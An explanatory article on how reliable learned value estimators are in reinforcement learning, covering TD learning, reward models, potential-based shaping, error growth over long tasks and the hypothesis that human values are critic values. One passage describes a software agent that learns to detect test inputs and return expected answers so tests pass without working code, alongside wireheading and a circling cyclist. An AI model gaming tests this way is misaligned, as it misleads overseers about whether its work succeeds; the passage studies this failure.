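# Reliability of learned value estimators for long-horizon goals in reinforcement learning

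## What a value estimator predicts and when it can be relied on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent may be a program that plays chess, a controller for a robot arm or a language model that writes software. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to find out by trial which actions bring the most reward over the whole task. This is hard when the reward comes late, as in chess, where it depends only on the final result. Many systems deal with the delay by learning a running prediction of how much reward is still to come. The function that makes this prediction is called a value estimator, or critic, and the agent acts on its output long before anyone can check it against the outcome.

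Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Sutton (1988) set out the general method, temporal-difference learning, and counted Samuel's program as its earliest use.

A software agent built on a language model faces the same difficulty. It might take 200 steps to write a program that someone requested, reading files, writing code and running tests. Users then try the program, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it works for them and 0 otherwise. Every earlier step has a reward of 0, so at step 120 the agent has to decide what to do next with a half-finished program and no reward so far.

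### Returns, policies and values

The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, later rewards are not discounted, so a successful run of the software agent has a return of 1 from every step. With γ = 0.99, the return from the first step of the same run is only about 0.135, and with γ = 0.9 it is less than a billionth.

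A policy, or actor, is the part of the agent that chooses actions, usually by giving each one a probability. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V is therefore the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state.

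For the software agent with γ = 1, V(s) is the probability that the program will end up working. Suppose a test exposes a bug at step 120, and the agent can either patch it or rewrite the whole module. The chance of final success is 0.7 after a patch and 0.4 after a rewrite. The policy picks the patch with probability ⅔. Then V = ⅔ × 0.7 + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.6, and the advantage is +0.1 for the patch and −0.2 for the rewrite.

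A value depends on both the state and the policy. A half-finished program has a higher value for an agent that repairs its own mistakes well than for one that doesn't. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) makes this point about language models' partial answers, distinguishing the expected result of continuing the text from the quality of the text so far. The correct values therefore change whenever training changes the policy.

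### Waiting for the outcome, or learning from the next estimate

The Monte Carlo method is the direct way to learn a value. The agent finishes the task, and the learning algorithm then moves the estimate for every state it visited toward the return that followed. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes this target as unbiased but possibly very noisy. For example, when the software agent is in a state with a true value of 0.6, a single run from there returns either 1 or 0. Estimating the value to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 runs, which from step 120 means 8,000 further steps.

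Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a single step the agent has a reward r and a new state s′, and the critic already holds an estimate for s′. The algorithm computes the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) by a fraction α of it, the step size. The justification is that the true values satisfy the Bellman equation: V(s) equals the expected value of r + γV(s′). If the estimates are right, δ averages out to zero. Training one estimate on another in this way is bootstrapping. (The same quantity will recur in research on dopamine, where it serves as a model of what certain neurons signal.)

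Suppose an agent always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end, and only the last move brings a reward, of 1. Let γ = 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let α = 1, so that each update fully replaces the old estimate. On the first pass, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for the moves out of A and B, and δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 for the move out of C. On the second pass, C's estimate is 1, so δ for the move out of B is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. A's estimate does not change until the third pass, when B's estimate is 0.9 and δ for the move out of A is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81.

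| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After pass 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward moves back one step per pass. A Monte Carlo update would have filled in the whole bottom row after the first pass, since the returns from A, B and C were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With a smaller step size of 0.5, TD learning still reaches A on the third pass, but V(A) is only about 0.10 at that point.

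By the same arithmetic, the software agent would need 200 runs through the same states before the users' verdict affected the estimate for step 1. Real critics are neural networks, which generalise from one state to similar ones, and some techniques speed the transfer. Updating from the end backwards, for example, settles the chain above in one pass. But Xu and colleagues start from the fact that a one-step target still carries value back by one transition per update, and that the small errors of many such updates can add up over a long task.

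TD learning has an advantage when data are scarce. Suppose the software agent has reached the state "all tests pass" in eight runs, six of which ended with a working program. One of the two failed runs reached that state through an unusual database redesign that no other run tried. Monte Carlo learning gives the redesign a value of 0, because the only run that tried it failed. TD learning, repeated on these eight runs until the estimates settle, gives it 0.75, because it led to a state from which six of eight runs succeeded. If "all tests pass" captures everything about the program that matters for its future, the failure was bad luck and 0.75 is the better forecast, but if the redesign left a flaw that the tests miss, 0 is closer to the truth. The efficiency of TD learning therefore depends on how much the state description leaves out. Sutton argued that TD methods converge faster and predict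 better than methods that wait for the outcome. Small experiments tend to support this, but no theorem guarantees it for every task.

The two methods are the two extremes of a range. If the estimates stay fixed during a run, the discounted sum of its prediction errors equals the difference between the actual return and the first estimate. An algorithm can therefore count later errors in full, or use a parameter λ to give them progressively less weight. At λ = 0 it learns only from the next estimate, and at λ = 1 it learns from the actual return. Venkatraman and colleagues, who train language models, keep λ at 1 throughout because, they argue, lower values let the critic's errors bias the training.

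### Reward function, reward model, value estimator

Several components of these systems output a number for how good something is, and researchers sometimes use the same name for different components.

The reward function defines the task. In chess, it is the rule that a win counts as 1, and for the software agent, it is the users' verdict. It does not have to be learned.

A reward model is a learned substitute for a reward function that nobody knows how to write down, such as one for helpful answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a replacement for the environment as the source of reward, and as a proxy for what people want. Usually, a judge compares two answers to the same request, and the model learns a score r for each such that the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns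 any number into a probability. Adding 5 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

A reward model of this kind scores a finished answer, while a value estimator predicts the reward an unfinished answer will receive. Nikulkov tested seven standard reward models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on both complete and partial answers. The models picked the preferred of two complete answers 84 to 94 percent of the time. When they were given only the first half of each answer, their accuracy was 48 to 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training objective. One pulls every intermediate score toward the final score, which is the Monte Carlo target, and the other pulls it toward the score at the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is the TD target. In the largest model, accuracy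 on half-answers rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, and accuracy on full answers hardly changed. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on half-answers rose only from 52.3 to 57.6 percent.

The "secretly" in Nikulkov's title is a bit strong, because ordinary reward models were poor value estimators until he trained them to be better ones. The experiment shows that one network can serve as both reward model and value estimator, and that the improvement comes from the training target. However, the improved model predicts its own final score, which is only as good as the reward model itself. In Nikulkov's own check, its intermediate scores also matched the expected final score only approximately.

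A model called a reward model can also be a value estimator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an "outcome reward model" as one that outputs, at every token, the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Its training target at every token is whether the finished answer was correct, so by the definitions above it is a Monte Carlo value estimator for the policy that generated the training answers. A "process reward model" instead grades each reasoning step as correct or incorrect, and the textbook warns that these grades may not track whether the reasoning is on the right path. A correct step can lead to a dead end, and the agent may still fix an incorrect one later.

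### What the estimates are for

Critics are most often used to train the policy. After each run, the algorithm uses the critic to estimate each action's advantage, then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a run of the software agent fails, and the critic's estimate was 0.9 until the agent deleted a configuration file at step 130, and 0.1 from then on. One way to estimate each action's advantage is to subtract the critic's estimate from the final return. This assigns −0.9 to the deletion, but also to every earlier step, even though those steps didn't cause the failure. The prediction error δ assigns −0.8 to the deletion, −0.1 to the last step, when the run is judged a failure, and 0 to every other step. It isolates the deletion much better, but it is right only if the critic's estimates before and after the deletion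 were right. The first method tolerates critic errors better because, as Venkatraman and colleagues explain, an imperfect critic used this way makes training noisier without biasing its average direction.

An agent can also use the critic to choose its actions, by computing Q for every available action and taking the one with the highest value. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games, works this way. The critic's errors then directly affect what the agent does, because it will take a worse action if Q overestimates that action enough to rank it first.

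Finally, a critic can estimate how well a plan will turn out before it is finished. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched possible continuations of a game, guided partly by a value network that estimated the program's chance of winning from an unfinished position. The software agent could likewise start five designs, work on each for twenty steps and keep the one with the highest estimate.

Estimating the value of a partial solution can be nearly as hard as completing it. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a language model to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time. To evaluate a partly filled grid, a critic has to determine whether the entries so far fit a complete solution, which requires solving much of the puzzle. When they gave the solved grid to the critic but not the policy, the policy learned better than with an ordinary critic. They attributed the size of this gain, the largest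 in their four experiments, partly to the length of the task.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Calling a value estimator reliable may mean that its estimates are accurate. If it gives a state a value of 0.8, about 80 of 100 runs continued from that state should end in success. The value error is the difference between the estimate and the true expected return. The straightforward way to measure it is to run the policy to the end many times and compare the average return with the estimate. Checking the training loss needs no extra runs, but for a critic trained by TD learning, that loss measures how well each estimate agrees with the next one, not how accurate it is. Xu and colleagues show that this agreement can be close at every step while the estimate at the start of the task is badly wrong.

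For many purposes, a value estimator only needs to rank the options correctly. Suppose again that the patch has a true value of 0.7 and the rewrite 0.4. A critic that outputs 0.9 and 0.6 is off by 0.2 on both, but it gets their order and the gap between them right. A critic that outputs 0.54 and 0.56 has smaller errors, 0.16 each, but recommends the wrong action. An agent choosing between the two actions needs the first critic, while a manager who wants to abandon every run with less than an even chance of success needs accurate values, not just a correct ranking. Nikulkov's 88.9 percent is how often the better of two half-answers received the higher score, so it measures ranking and not whether the scores themselves were right.

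A stricter requirement is that the critic's estimates remain accurate and correctly ranked when the agent searches for high scores. A critic may be accurate on average over the states the agent ordinarily visits. But if the agent generates a thousand candidate edits and takes the one with the highest estimate, the resulting state is not typical of those. It may have scored highest because it is good or because the critic greatly overestimates its value, and comparing more candidates creates more opportunities to select an overestimated one. Testing the critic on ordinary runs gives little information about its reliability under this kind of search.

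In the last sense, a critic is reliable if the reward it predicts reflects the intended goal. Suppose the software company finds the users' verdict too slow to collect and replaces it with an automated test suite, so that the agent receives 1 when all the tests pass. A critic whose action values were exact in every state would be reliable in each of the earlier senses, because its predictions would be accurate, it would rank the options correctly, and a search would find no errors to exploit. The agent might still learn to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The critic would correctly give that code a high value, because the tests do pass. Comparing its predictions with the rewards would not expose the problem, since the two agree, so someone would have to take the program back to the users to discover it.

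## How rewards give value to abstract goals and keep it accurate

The software agent gets a reward only for a program that works for its users, not for writing well-structured code. But if well-structured programs usually end up working, a critic trained on enough runs will give a high value to half-finished programs with a good structure. An abstract goal such as good structure gains value because it predicts reward, and it should lose that value when it no longer does.

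### How an unrewarded state gains and loses value

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.75 for the state "all tests pass" and 0 for the state "the code is well structured". Let γ = 1 and the step size α = 0.1. When the agent first moves from well-structured code to passing tests, the prediction error is 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and the estimate for well-structured code rises to 0.075 before any user has seen the program. If 80 percent of well-structured programs go on to pass their tests and the rest never do, the estimate levels off near 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

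The same rule can also lower the value. Suppose the agent begins to spend so many of its 200 steps on structure that only 20 percent of its well-structured programs pass the tests. Most of the prediction errors are then negative, and the estimate falls toward 0.15.

Rats learn through similar chains, a process psychologists call second-order conditioning. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes an experiment by Maes and colleagues in which rats first learned that a tone predicted food. The experimenters then paired a light with the tone, and the rats came to respond to the light as a sign of food. When the experimenters prevented a prediction error by inhibiting dopamine neurons as the light gave way to the tone, the rats responded less to the light.

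The order of training affects whether a cue gains value from a second cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) tested whether rats would work to obtain a cue. The rats worked for a cue that had appeared with an already valuable second cue, but not if the two had appeared together only before the second cue predicted any reward. TD learning gives the same result, because the second cue's value was still 0 during that early pairing, so there was no prediction error to learn from.

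Well-structured programs all look different, unlike a tone that sounds the same every time, so the critic can attach a value to "well structured" only if it represents many different programs as similar. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that reward encourages this. If one action leads from each of four different situations to the same rewarded situation, he argues, a successful organism should develop a single concept for the four. His example from machine learning is DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, whose network gave similar internal representations to some Space Invaders screens that looked different but had similar values.

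A concept of this kind lets the critic estimate the value of a program unlike any it was trained on, though the estimate may be wrong. If the critic learned the value of structure from large web services, it may overvalue structure in a script that someone will run once and delete.

### How fast outcomes correct a wrong value

Suppose the critic's estimate for some state is 10 and the true value is 2. With a step size of 0.1, each outcome removes a tenth of the remaining error. The first outcome lowers the estimate to 10 + 0.1 × (2 − 10) = 9.2, and the second lowers it to 8.48. After n outcomes the error is

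8 × 0.9ⁿ

which is 0.52 after 26 outcomes and 0.47 after 27. It therefore takes 27 resolved outcomes to bring the error below 0.5.

This takes less than half an hour if an outcome arrives every minute, but two years and three months if one arrives every month. In the monthly case, the agent acts on an inflated estimate the whole time, and after a year the estimate is still about 4.3, more than twice the true value.

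A larger step size would help the critic learn from few outcomes. With α = 0.5, the error falls below 0.5 after five outcomes. But real outcomes vary, and a larger step size also makes the estimate noisier because each outcome moves it further. If the outcomes are independent and scatter around 2, the estimate never settles completely. Its standard deviation stays at about 23 percent of that of a single outcome when α = 0.1, and at about 58 percent when α = 0.5.

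Bootstrapping avoids only part of the delay. The software agent can run its tests within minutes, so its estimate for well-structured code can quickly come into line with its estimate for "all tests pass". But if users take a month to judge the software, the estimate for "all tests pass" still improves at a monthly pace, and any error in it carries over to the estimate for well-structured code.

### What discounting does to distant rewards

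The discount factor, γ, determines how much a correct value depends on a distant outcome. A reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away contributes γ¹⁰⁰⁰ to the present value, which is about 0.00004 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.905 with γ = 0.9999. An agent with the lower factor would choose an immediate reward of 0.0001 over the distant reward, and this choice would be correct under its training objective. The distant reward also adds so little to the agent's value estimates that a tiny error elsewhere can hide it.

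Adding an intermediate goal does not change how little a distant reward is worth at the start. Suppose the agent reaches well-structured code after 950 steps and receives a reward of 1 after another 50. With γ = 0.99, the well-structured state has a value of 0.61, but discounting that over the first 950 steps leaves only 0.00004 at the start. The intermediate goal therefore helps the agent once it is close but gives it almost no reason to begin working toward that goal.

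Raising the discount factor γ gives distant rewards more weight, but it also gives more weight to mistakes about the distant future. Another remedy is reward shaping, which gives the agent intermediate rewards before it reaches the goal, though this can go badly wrong.

### Why an agent can collect rewards, but not changes in value, by going in circles

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described training a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal.

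Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for the change in potential at each move:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Consider three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Their discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

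Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum, called a telescoping sum, therefore depends only on where the agent starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes.

Now let the software agent go round a loop of three states: tangled code (A, potential 2), partly restructured code (B, potential 5) and well-structured code (C, potential 9). From C it undoes its work and returns to A. With γ = 1, three ways of paying it give these results:

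| Move | Change in potential | Bonus for improvements only | Potential paid on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | +3 | 3 | 5 |
| B → C | +4 | 4 | 9 |
| C → A | −7 | 0 | 2 |
| One lap | 0 | 7 | 16 |

Over a hundred laps, the agent would earn a total of 0 under the first scheme, 700 under the second and 1,600 under the third. The second scheme repeats the mistake made with the cyclist. The third treats a value as a reward, so the agent receives it again every time it comes back.

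The agent still gains nothing by circling when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses for the three moves are 2.5, 3.1 and −7.2, and their discounted sum is 2.5 + 2.79 − 5.83 = −0.54. If the agent circles forever, the total approaches −Φ(A) = −2. Any other endless route from A has the same total, and so does finishing the task if the final state has a potential of 0. The bonuses therefore give the agent no reason to prefer one route to another.

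Ng and colleagues proved that adding such bonuses does not change the optimal policies. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a short version of the proof. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the optimal action values turns it into the Bellman equation for the task with bonuses. The new action values are therefore the old ones minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the ranking of the actions does not change.

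The last two terms of the TD prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), are also a potential-based bonus, with the critic's value estimate as the potential. An agent that learns from δ gains credit for reaching a better state and loses credit when it leaves. The value estimates can therefore guide the agent without giving it extra reward to accumulate.

A potential is in effect a first guess at the value. Ng and colleagues built potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals already reached. Klassen describes a task in which an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and each subgoal reached raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the goal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner that receives the bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one that receives none but starts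 with Φ(s) added to its action values, given the same experiences. Experience can therefore correct a bad potential, as it corrects any other estimate.

The correction may still be very slow. Wiewiora points out that when the initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. The theorem guarantees that the best policy remains the best, but it does not limit how long the agent takes to find it. The 1999 result also assumed fixed potentials, while a critic's estimates change as it learns. *Reward Shaping* notes that Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that vary over time.

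### The hypothesis that people's values are critic values

People pursue goals far more abstract than well-structured code. Seth Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, proposes that they do so by the same mechanism. On his hypothesis, a human value is very nearly what the word means in reinforcement learning: an estimate of discounted future reward. When someone values freedom, the brain's representation of freedom triggers a release of dopamine, much as a red light does in a mouse that has learned to expect food three seconds later. The subgoals of daily work would lie on the same scale. Herd's own example is writing one function as part of a longer program. (Part of the appeal for him is that engineers might be able to read and edit the critic of an artificial system built this way.)

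Herd credits the neuroscientist Read Montague with the same theory. A review of Montague's 2006 book *Why Choose This Book?* in American Scientist (2007) explains the mechanism through Wolfram Schultz's experiments with monkeys. The monkeys' dopamine neurons fired at first when the animals received a slice of apple, and later when they heard the dispenser click. Montague argues that in people this transfer can repeat many times, until an idea motivates them more than food does. He calls the capacity to value arbitrary things "a kind of behavioral superpower", citing hunger strikes as an example. The reviewer complains that the book has little on how the neural circuits work and leaves out forms of learning other than reinforcement.

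Sotala had proposed a similar definition in 2016, suggesting that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that feelings attached to those concepts may encode part of the value function. He added that people come to value such concepts for their own sake, which goes further than the TD rule. Under that rule, a concept keeps its value only as long as rewards continue to confirm it or it goes untested.

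The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, as Herd acknowledges. Most of the good experiments concern animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead. In people, brain scans show similar activity for money and social rewards. In monkeys, dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a drink of water even when the information cannot change how much water the monkeys get. These findings fit the hypothesis but do not test it on an idea like freedom. Even a dopamine response to the thought of freedom would not be conclusive, since *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports dopamine responses in rats to neutral cues that came with no reward.

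One commenter on Herd's post doubted that preferences belong to the critic alone. He argued that a person who has never tried heroin avoids it because of what the actor has learned, even though the critic would respond strongly to the drug. Herd replied that the critic had trained the actor, and that it also evaluates the outcomes people foresee when they plan.

### Whether a critic could reward itself by imagining

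If the thought of freedom produces a reward signal, a person could in principle sit and think about freedom all day, which would be a form of wireheading. Herd raises this problem and answers that the critic must learn to distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan that will bring it about. He thinks this should be fairly easy to learn.

Another commenter, probably Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist who has written several papers with Herd, was not persuaded. The comment carries only a user name, but it matches the one on Zotero's *Randall C. O'Reilly* profile. He asked how a critic could learn new abstract values at all, and how it could tell reality from imagination. He wrote that an open-ended critic is "just too easy to short-circuit". He would rather ground human motivation in basic survival needs and a built-in drive to share with others. He conceded that a critic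 grounded in social approval can also go wrong when members of a group keep rewarding one another for shared beliefs, as in a cult.

In the loop of three states, suppose the value of sitting at a desk is 2 and the value of imagining freedom is 9. With γ = 1, starting the daydream produces a prediction error of +7 and ending it produces −7. The two cancel, and because no reward follows, repetition lowers the daydream's value to that of the desk. Imagining therefore brings no steady gain if the critic only predicts reward. The danger arises if the brain treats the dopamine signal itself as a reward, because every daydream is then rewarded, as in the last column of the table.

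A daydream that continues is harder to correct because each step leads back to the same state. With no reward, the prediction error is γV − V, or −(1 − γ)V. A discount factor near 1 makes distant rewards count, but it also makes this error very small, so a value that no reward supports persists. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the value takes about 690 steps to halve. With γ = 0.9999 it takes about 69,000, and with γ = 1 it never falls.

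Herd replies that the body's needs interrupt daydreams about reward. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be hungry in the evening, and someone who argues online about freedom for months may run out of money and then value both the arguments and the idea of freedom less. Herd adds that imagined events produce weaker signals than real ones, and that a brain that can learn that a remote cue predicts reward can also learn which cues predict no reward. This is plausible for hunger, which arrives within hours and has an obvious remedy, but less convincing for an ideal like freedom, because a person may wait decades for the outcome and have many possible explanations for it.

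### What the blocking experiment shows

To support the claim that a critic can learn when to withhold its prediction, Herd points to experiments in which animals learn "blockers". In his example, a red light normally predicts food, but a blue light that comes on with it cancels the prediction. Two experiments match parts of this description, and they have different implications for the objection.

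In a blocking experiment, an animal first learns that a red light predicts food. The experimenter then turns on the red light together with a blue light and gives the same food. When the blue light is later tested alone, the animal has learned little or nothing about it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that this happens because all the cues present share a single prediction. If the red light contributes 1 and the blue light 0, the prediction is already 1 when the food arrives, so the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 and the blue light's contribution stays at 0. Dopamine neurons follow the same pattern. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that they do not respond when the blocked cue appears without a reward, but do respond when a reward follows it.

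Blocking does not support Herd's argument, which needs one cue to cancel the value of another. In blocking, a redundant cue only fails to gain value. The red and blue lights in the experiment still predict food when shown together, so if imagining were the blue light and freedom the red one, imagining freedom would keep its full value.

His description matches a procedure called conditioned inhibition, in which the red light alone comes with food and the red and blue lights together come with none. The first time both appear, the error is 0 − (1 + 0) = −1, which lowers the contributions of both. The red light regains its contribution on the trials where it appears alone, and learning settles at +1 for red and −1 for blue. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports matching responses in dopamine neurons. Their activity did not dip when no reward followed the inhibiting cue, and it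 rose strongly when one did.

This is closer to what Herd needs. If the brain has some internal mark of imagining, it could learn to subtract value whenever the mark is present. Suppose nine out of ten thoughts of freedom are daydreams followed by no reward, and the tenth is a real plan followed by a reward of 1. A critic without the mark would learn a value of 0.1 for both, which is too high for the daydreams and far too low for the plan. With the mark, it could learn 0 for the daydreams and 1 for the plan.

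But a blue light is easy to see, and the experimenter makes sure that food never follows it. The experiment doesn't show that the brain has an equally reliable mark for imagination, or that outcomes arrive often enough to teach it what the mark means. Conditioned inhibition therefore shows that Herd's answer is possible, but not that it is correct. It also doesn't explain how a critic learns new abstract values. Second-order conditioning offers a partial explanation, but tones and lights are much simpler than an abstract goal such as freedom.

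### The conditions for correction

For experience to correct a learned value, outcomes first have to arrive, and the agent's own choices affect whether they do. If the critic overestimates well-structured code, the agent will write more of it and find out. If it underestimates well-structured code, the agent may stop writing it, and the error can persist because nothing tests it. Sotala describes a person with a fear of snakes who turns down trips to the zoo and then grows anxious about any situation that might lead to an invitation. Staying away also deprives the person of the harmless visits that would reduce the fear. (Outcomes correct a value only toward the reward, of course, and the reward may itself miss the intended goal.)

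The critic must also credit the right cause for an outcome. Suppose the agent's early successful programs all had both long comments and a good structure, and the critic credited the comments. As long as the two features occur together, the critic's predictions are accurate, so its prediction errors average zero and the structure gets no credit, like the blocked blue light. The critic can learn which feature matters only from programs that have one without the other.

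Real outcomes also have to outweigh imagined ones, and the greater strength Herd attributes to them may not be enough. In the earlier example of a state with a true value of 2, the agent might imagine an outcome of 10 nine times for every real outcome. If both kinds count equally, the estimate settles around 9.2. If each real outcome counts ten times as much as an imagined one, with step sizes of 0.1 for real outcomes and 0.01 for imagined ones, the estimate still settles around 5.8. The frequency of imagined outcomes matters as much as their strength, unless the critic learns to discount them altogether.

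Finally, learning has to continue for the estimate to stay accurate. Some algorithms shrink the step size as data accumulate, so that the estimate is the average of all outcomes so far. This works well when the true value is stable, but adapts slowly when it changes. If 1,000 outcomes have averaged 10 and the true value then drops to 2, it takes 15,000 more outcomes to reduce the error to 0.5, compared with 27 for a fixed step size of 0.1. If engineers freeze the critic when training ends, its estimate for well-structured code will not change, no matter how many users report that their programs do not work.

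## How estimation errors grow with the length of a task

Small errors from bootstrapping can add up over a long task, even when the training loss is low. The total error depends on whether the individual errors cancel.

### Why a small loss can hide a large error

Xu and colleagues work out the sum for an agent that follows a fixed policy through H steps, with no randomness and no discounting. Let Qₜ be the critic's estimate at step t, Tₜ the true value and rₜ the reward. The value error is εₜ = Qₜ − Tₜ, and the one-step residual is

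eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁

The true values satisfy Tₜ = rₜ + Tₜ₊₁, so the reward in the residual equals Tₜ − Tₜ₊₁. Substituting this gives

eₜ = (Qₜ − Tₜ) − (Qₜ₊₁ − Tₜ₊₁) = εₜ − εₜ₊₁

Adding up the residuals from step t to the end cancels every intermediate error, as in the telescoping sum for shaping bonuses. If the critic's value estimate for the final state is exact, the sum equals εₜ, the value error at step t.

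Suppose the software agent's critic overrates each of the 200 steps by 0.002 relative to the next one. At the first step it is 0.4 too high, so it gives a run with an even chance of success a value of 0.9. The mean squared residual, which is the TD loss here, is only 0.000004. (The software agent's outcomes are partly random, but the sum still holds if one averages each residual over the possible next states.)

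Residuals of both signs partly cancel. If they average zero and are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the starting error is H times that of one residual. The TD loss equals the variance of one residual, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) starting error of

√(H × TD loss)

With a loss of 0.01, the typical error is 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000 steps. The software agent's critic would need a loss of about 0.00005 to keep the starting error near 0.1 over 200 steps.

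The telescoping sum holds for any critic at any point in training, but the square-root rule depends on assumptions about the residuals. Xu and colleagues treat them as noise that differs between training runs, with mean zero, the same variance at every step and at most weak correlation between steps. They note that the error can grow faster than this. If the residuals all have the same sign, they add up in proportion to H, so a loss of 0.01 over 10,000 steps could mean an error of 1,000 instead of 10. The error can also be smaller than the rule implies, because negatively correlated residuals cancel more fully, and a table with a separate entry for every state can in principle reach zero residuals. In a random environment, the measured loss also includes the unpredictability of the next state, which remains even when the critic is perfect.

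Discounting limits how much error accumulates, because a residual k steps ahead is weighted by γᵏ. With independent residuals, the error levels off at about 7 times the size of a single residual when γ = 0.99, and about 71 times when γ = 0.9999. But the lower discount factor shrinks distant rewards more than it shrinks the error. At γ = 0.99, residuals of only 0.0001 build up to an error of about 0.0007, which is larger than the discounted value of a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away.

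### The combination-lock experiments

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests how estimation errors accumulate on a task with known true values. The task, called a combination lock, is a chain of H states, each with a correct action that moves the agent forward and a wrong action that sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so the true value of a state under correct play is minus the number of steps left.

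Two versions of DQN were trained on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, one with ordinary one-step targets and the other with 64-step targets, which add up the next 64 logged rewards and then bootstrap from the critic's estimate. On the longest lock, the one-step version needs 4,096 bootstraps to carry a value from the end to the start, and the 64-step version needs 64. By the square-root rule, the 64-step version should have an eighth of the error at equal loss.

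The one-step and 64-step critics had similar TD errors, but the one-step critic's estimates were much further from the true values, and its success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Its errors also increased with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates gave little or no improvement. The comparison favoured 64-step targets because the data consisted of unbroken runs of correct or incorrect actions, so a mistake never came shortly after a correct action.

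The agent can still choose correctly when its value error is large. In state i, counting from 0, the correct action is worth i + 1 more than the wrong one. The estimates for both actions share the residuals from state i to the end, so these cancel in the comparison and only i + 1 residuals remain. The agent picks correctly unless these remaining residuals average at least 1 in the harmful direction. However, it has to choose correctly in every state, because a fixed policy with one wrong choice keeps returning to the start. Near the start, a single residual larger than 1 can cause this failure, and a longer lock has more states where the agent can choose wrongly.

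Xu and colleagues ran a similar test and found much faster growth than their own rule gives. On data without mistakes, the one-step critic's error rose by three orders of magnitude between H = 512 and H = 4,096. They averaged the error over all states and actions instead of measuring it at the start, but under their model that average also grows with √H. The possible patterns of residuals compare as follows:

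| Residuals | Growth in error when H rises eightfold |
|---|---|
| Independent, constant size | 2.8 times |
| Same sign, constant size | 8 times |
| Same sign, proportional to the value | up to 64 times |
| Measured by Xu and colleagues | about 1,000 times |

The third pattern can occur when a network shrinks its estimates toward zero. None of the three patterns comes close to the measurement, so the residuals must have been much larger on the long lock. If they were still independent, the mean squared residual would have had to rise about 125,000-fold, whereas the factor of 2.8 assumes it stays constant.

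Xu and colleagues do not explain the growth, but their training settings suggest a cause. DQN-style methods compute targets from a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic. At the update rate they list for their robot experiments, 0.005, this copy lags the critic by about 200 updates, and the lag recurs at every bootstrap. Carrying the final value back through the 512 states of the short lock would take about 100,000 updates, and through the 4,096 states of the long lock about 820,000. They trained for a million updates, about ten times what the short lock would need but only about 20% more than the long one would.

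If the final value had not yet reached the early states, their estimates would all be about equal, although each should be 1 lower than the next. Every residual would then be about 1 with the same sign, and the errors could reach the thousands. The training loss could still be small because it compares each estimate with the lagging copy, not with the critic's current estimates. This explanation is an inference, and it assumes the lock experiment used the same update rate. If it is right, part of the measured growth comes from unfinished learning and would disappear with longer training.

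### A billion transitions

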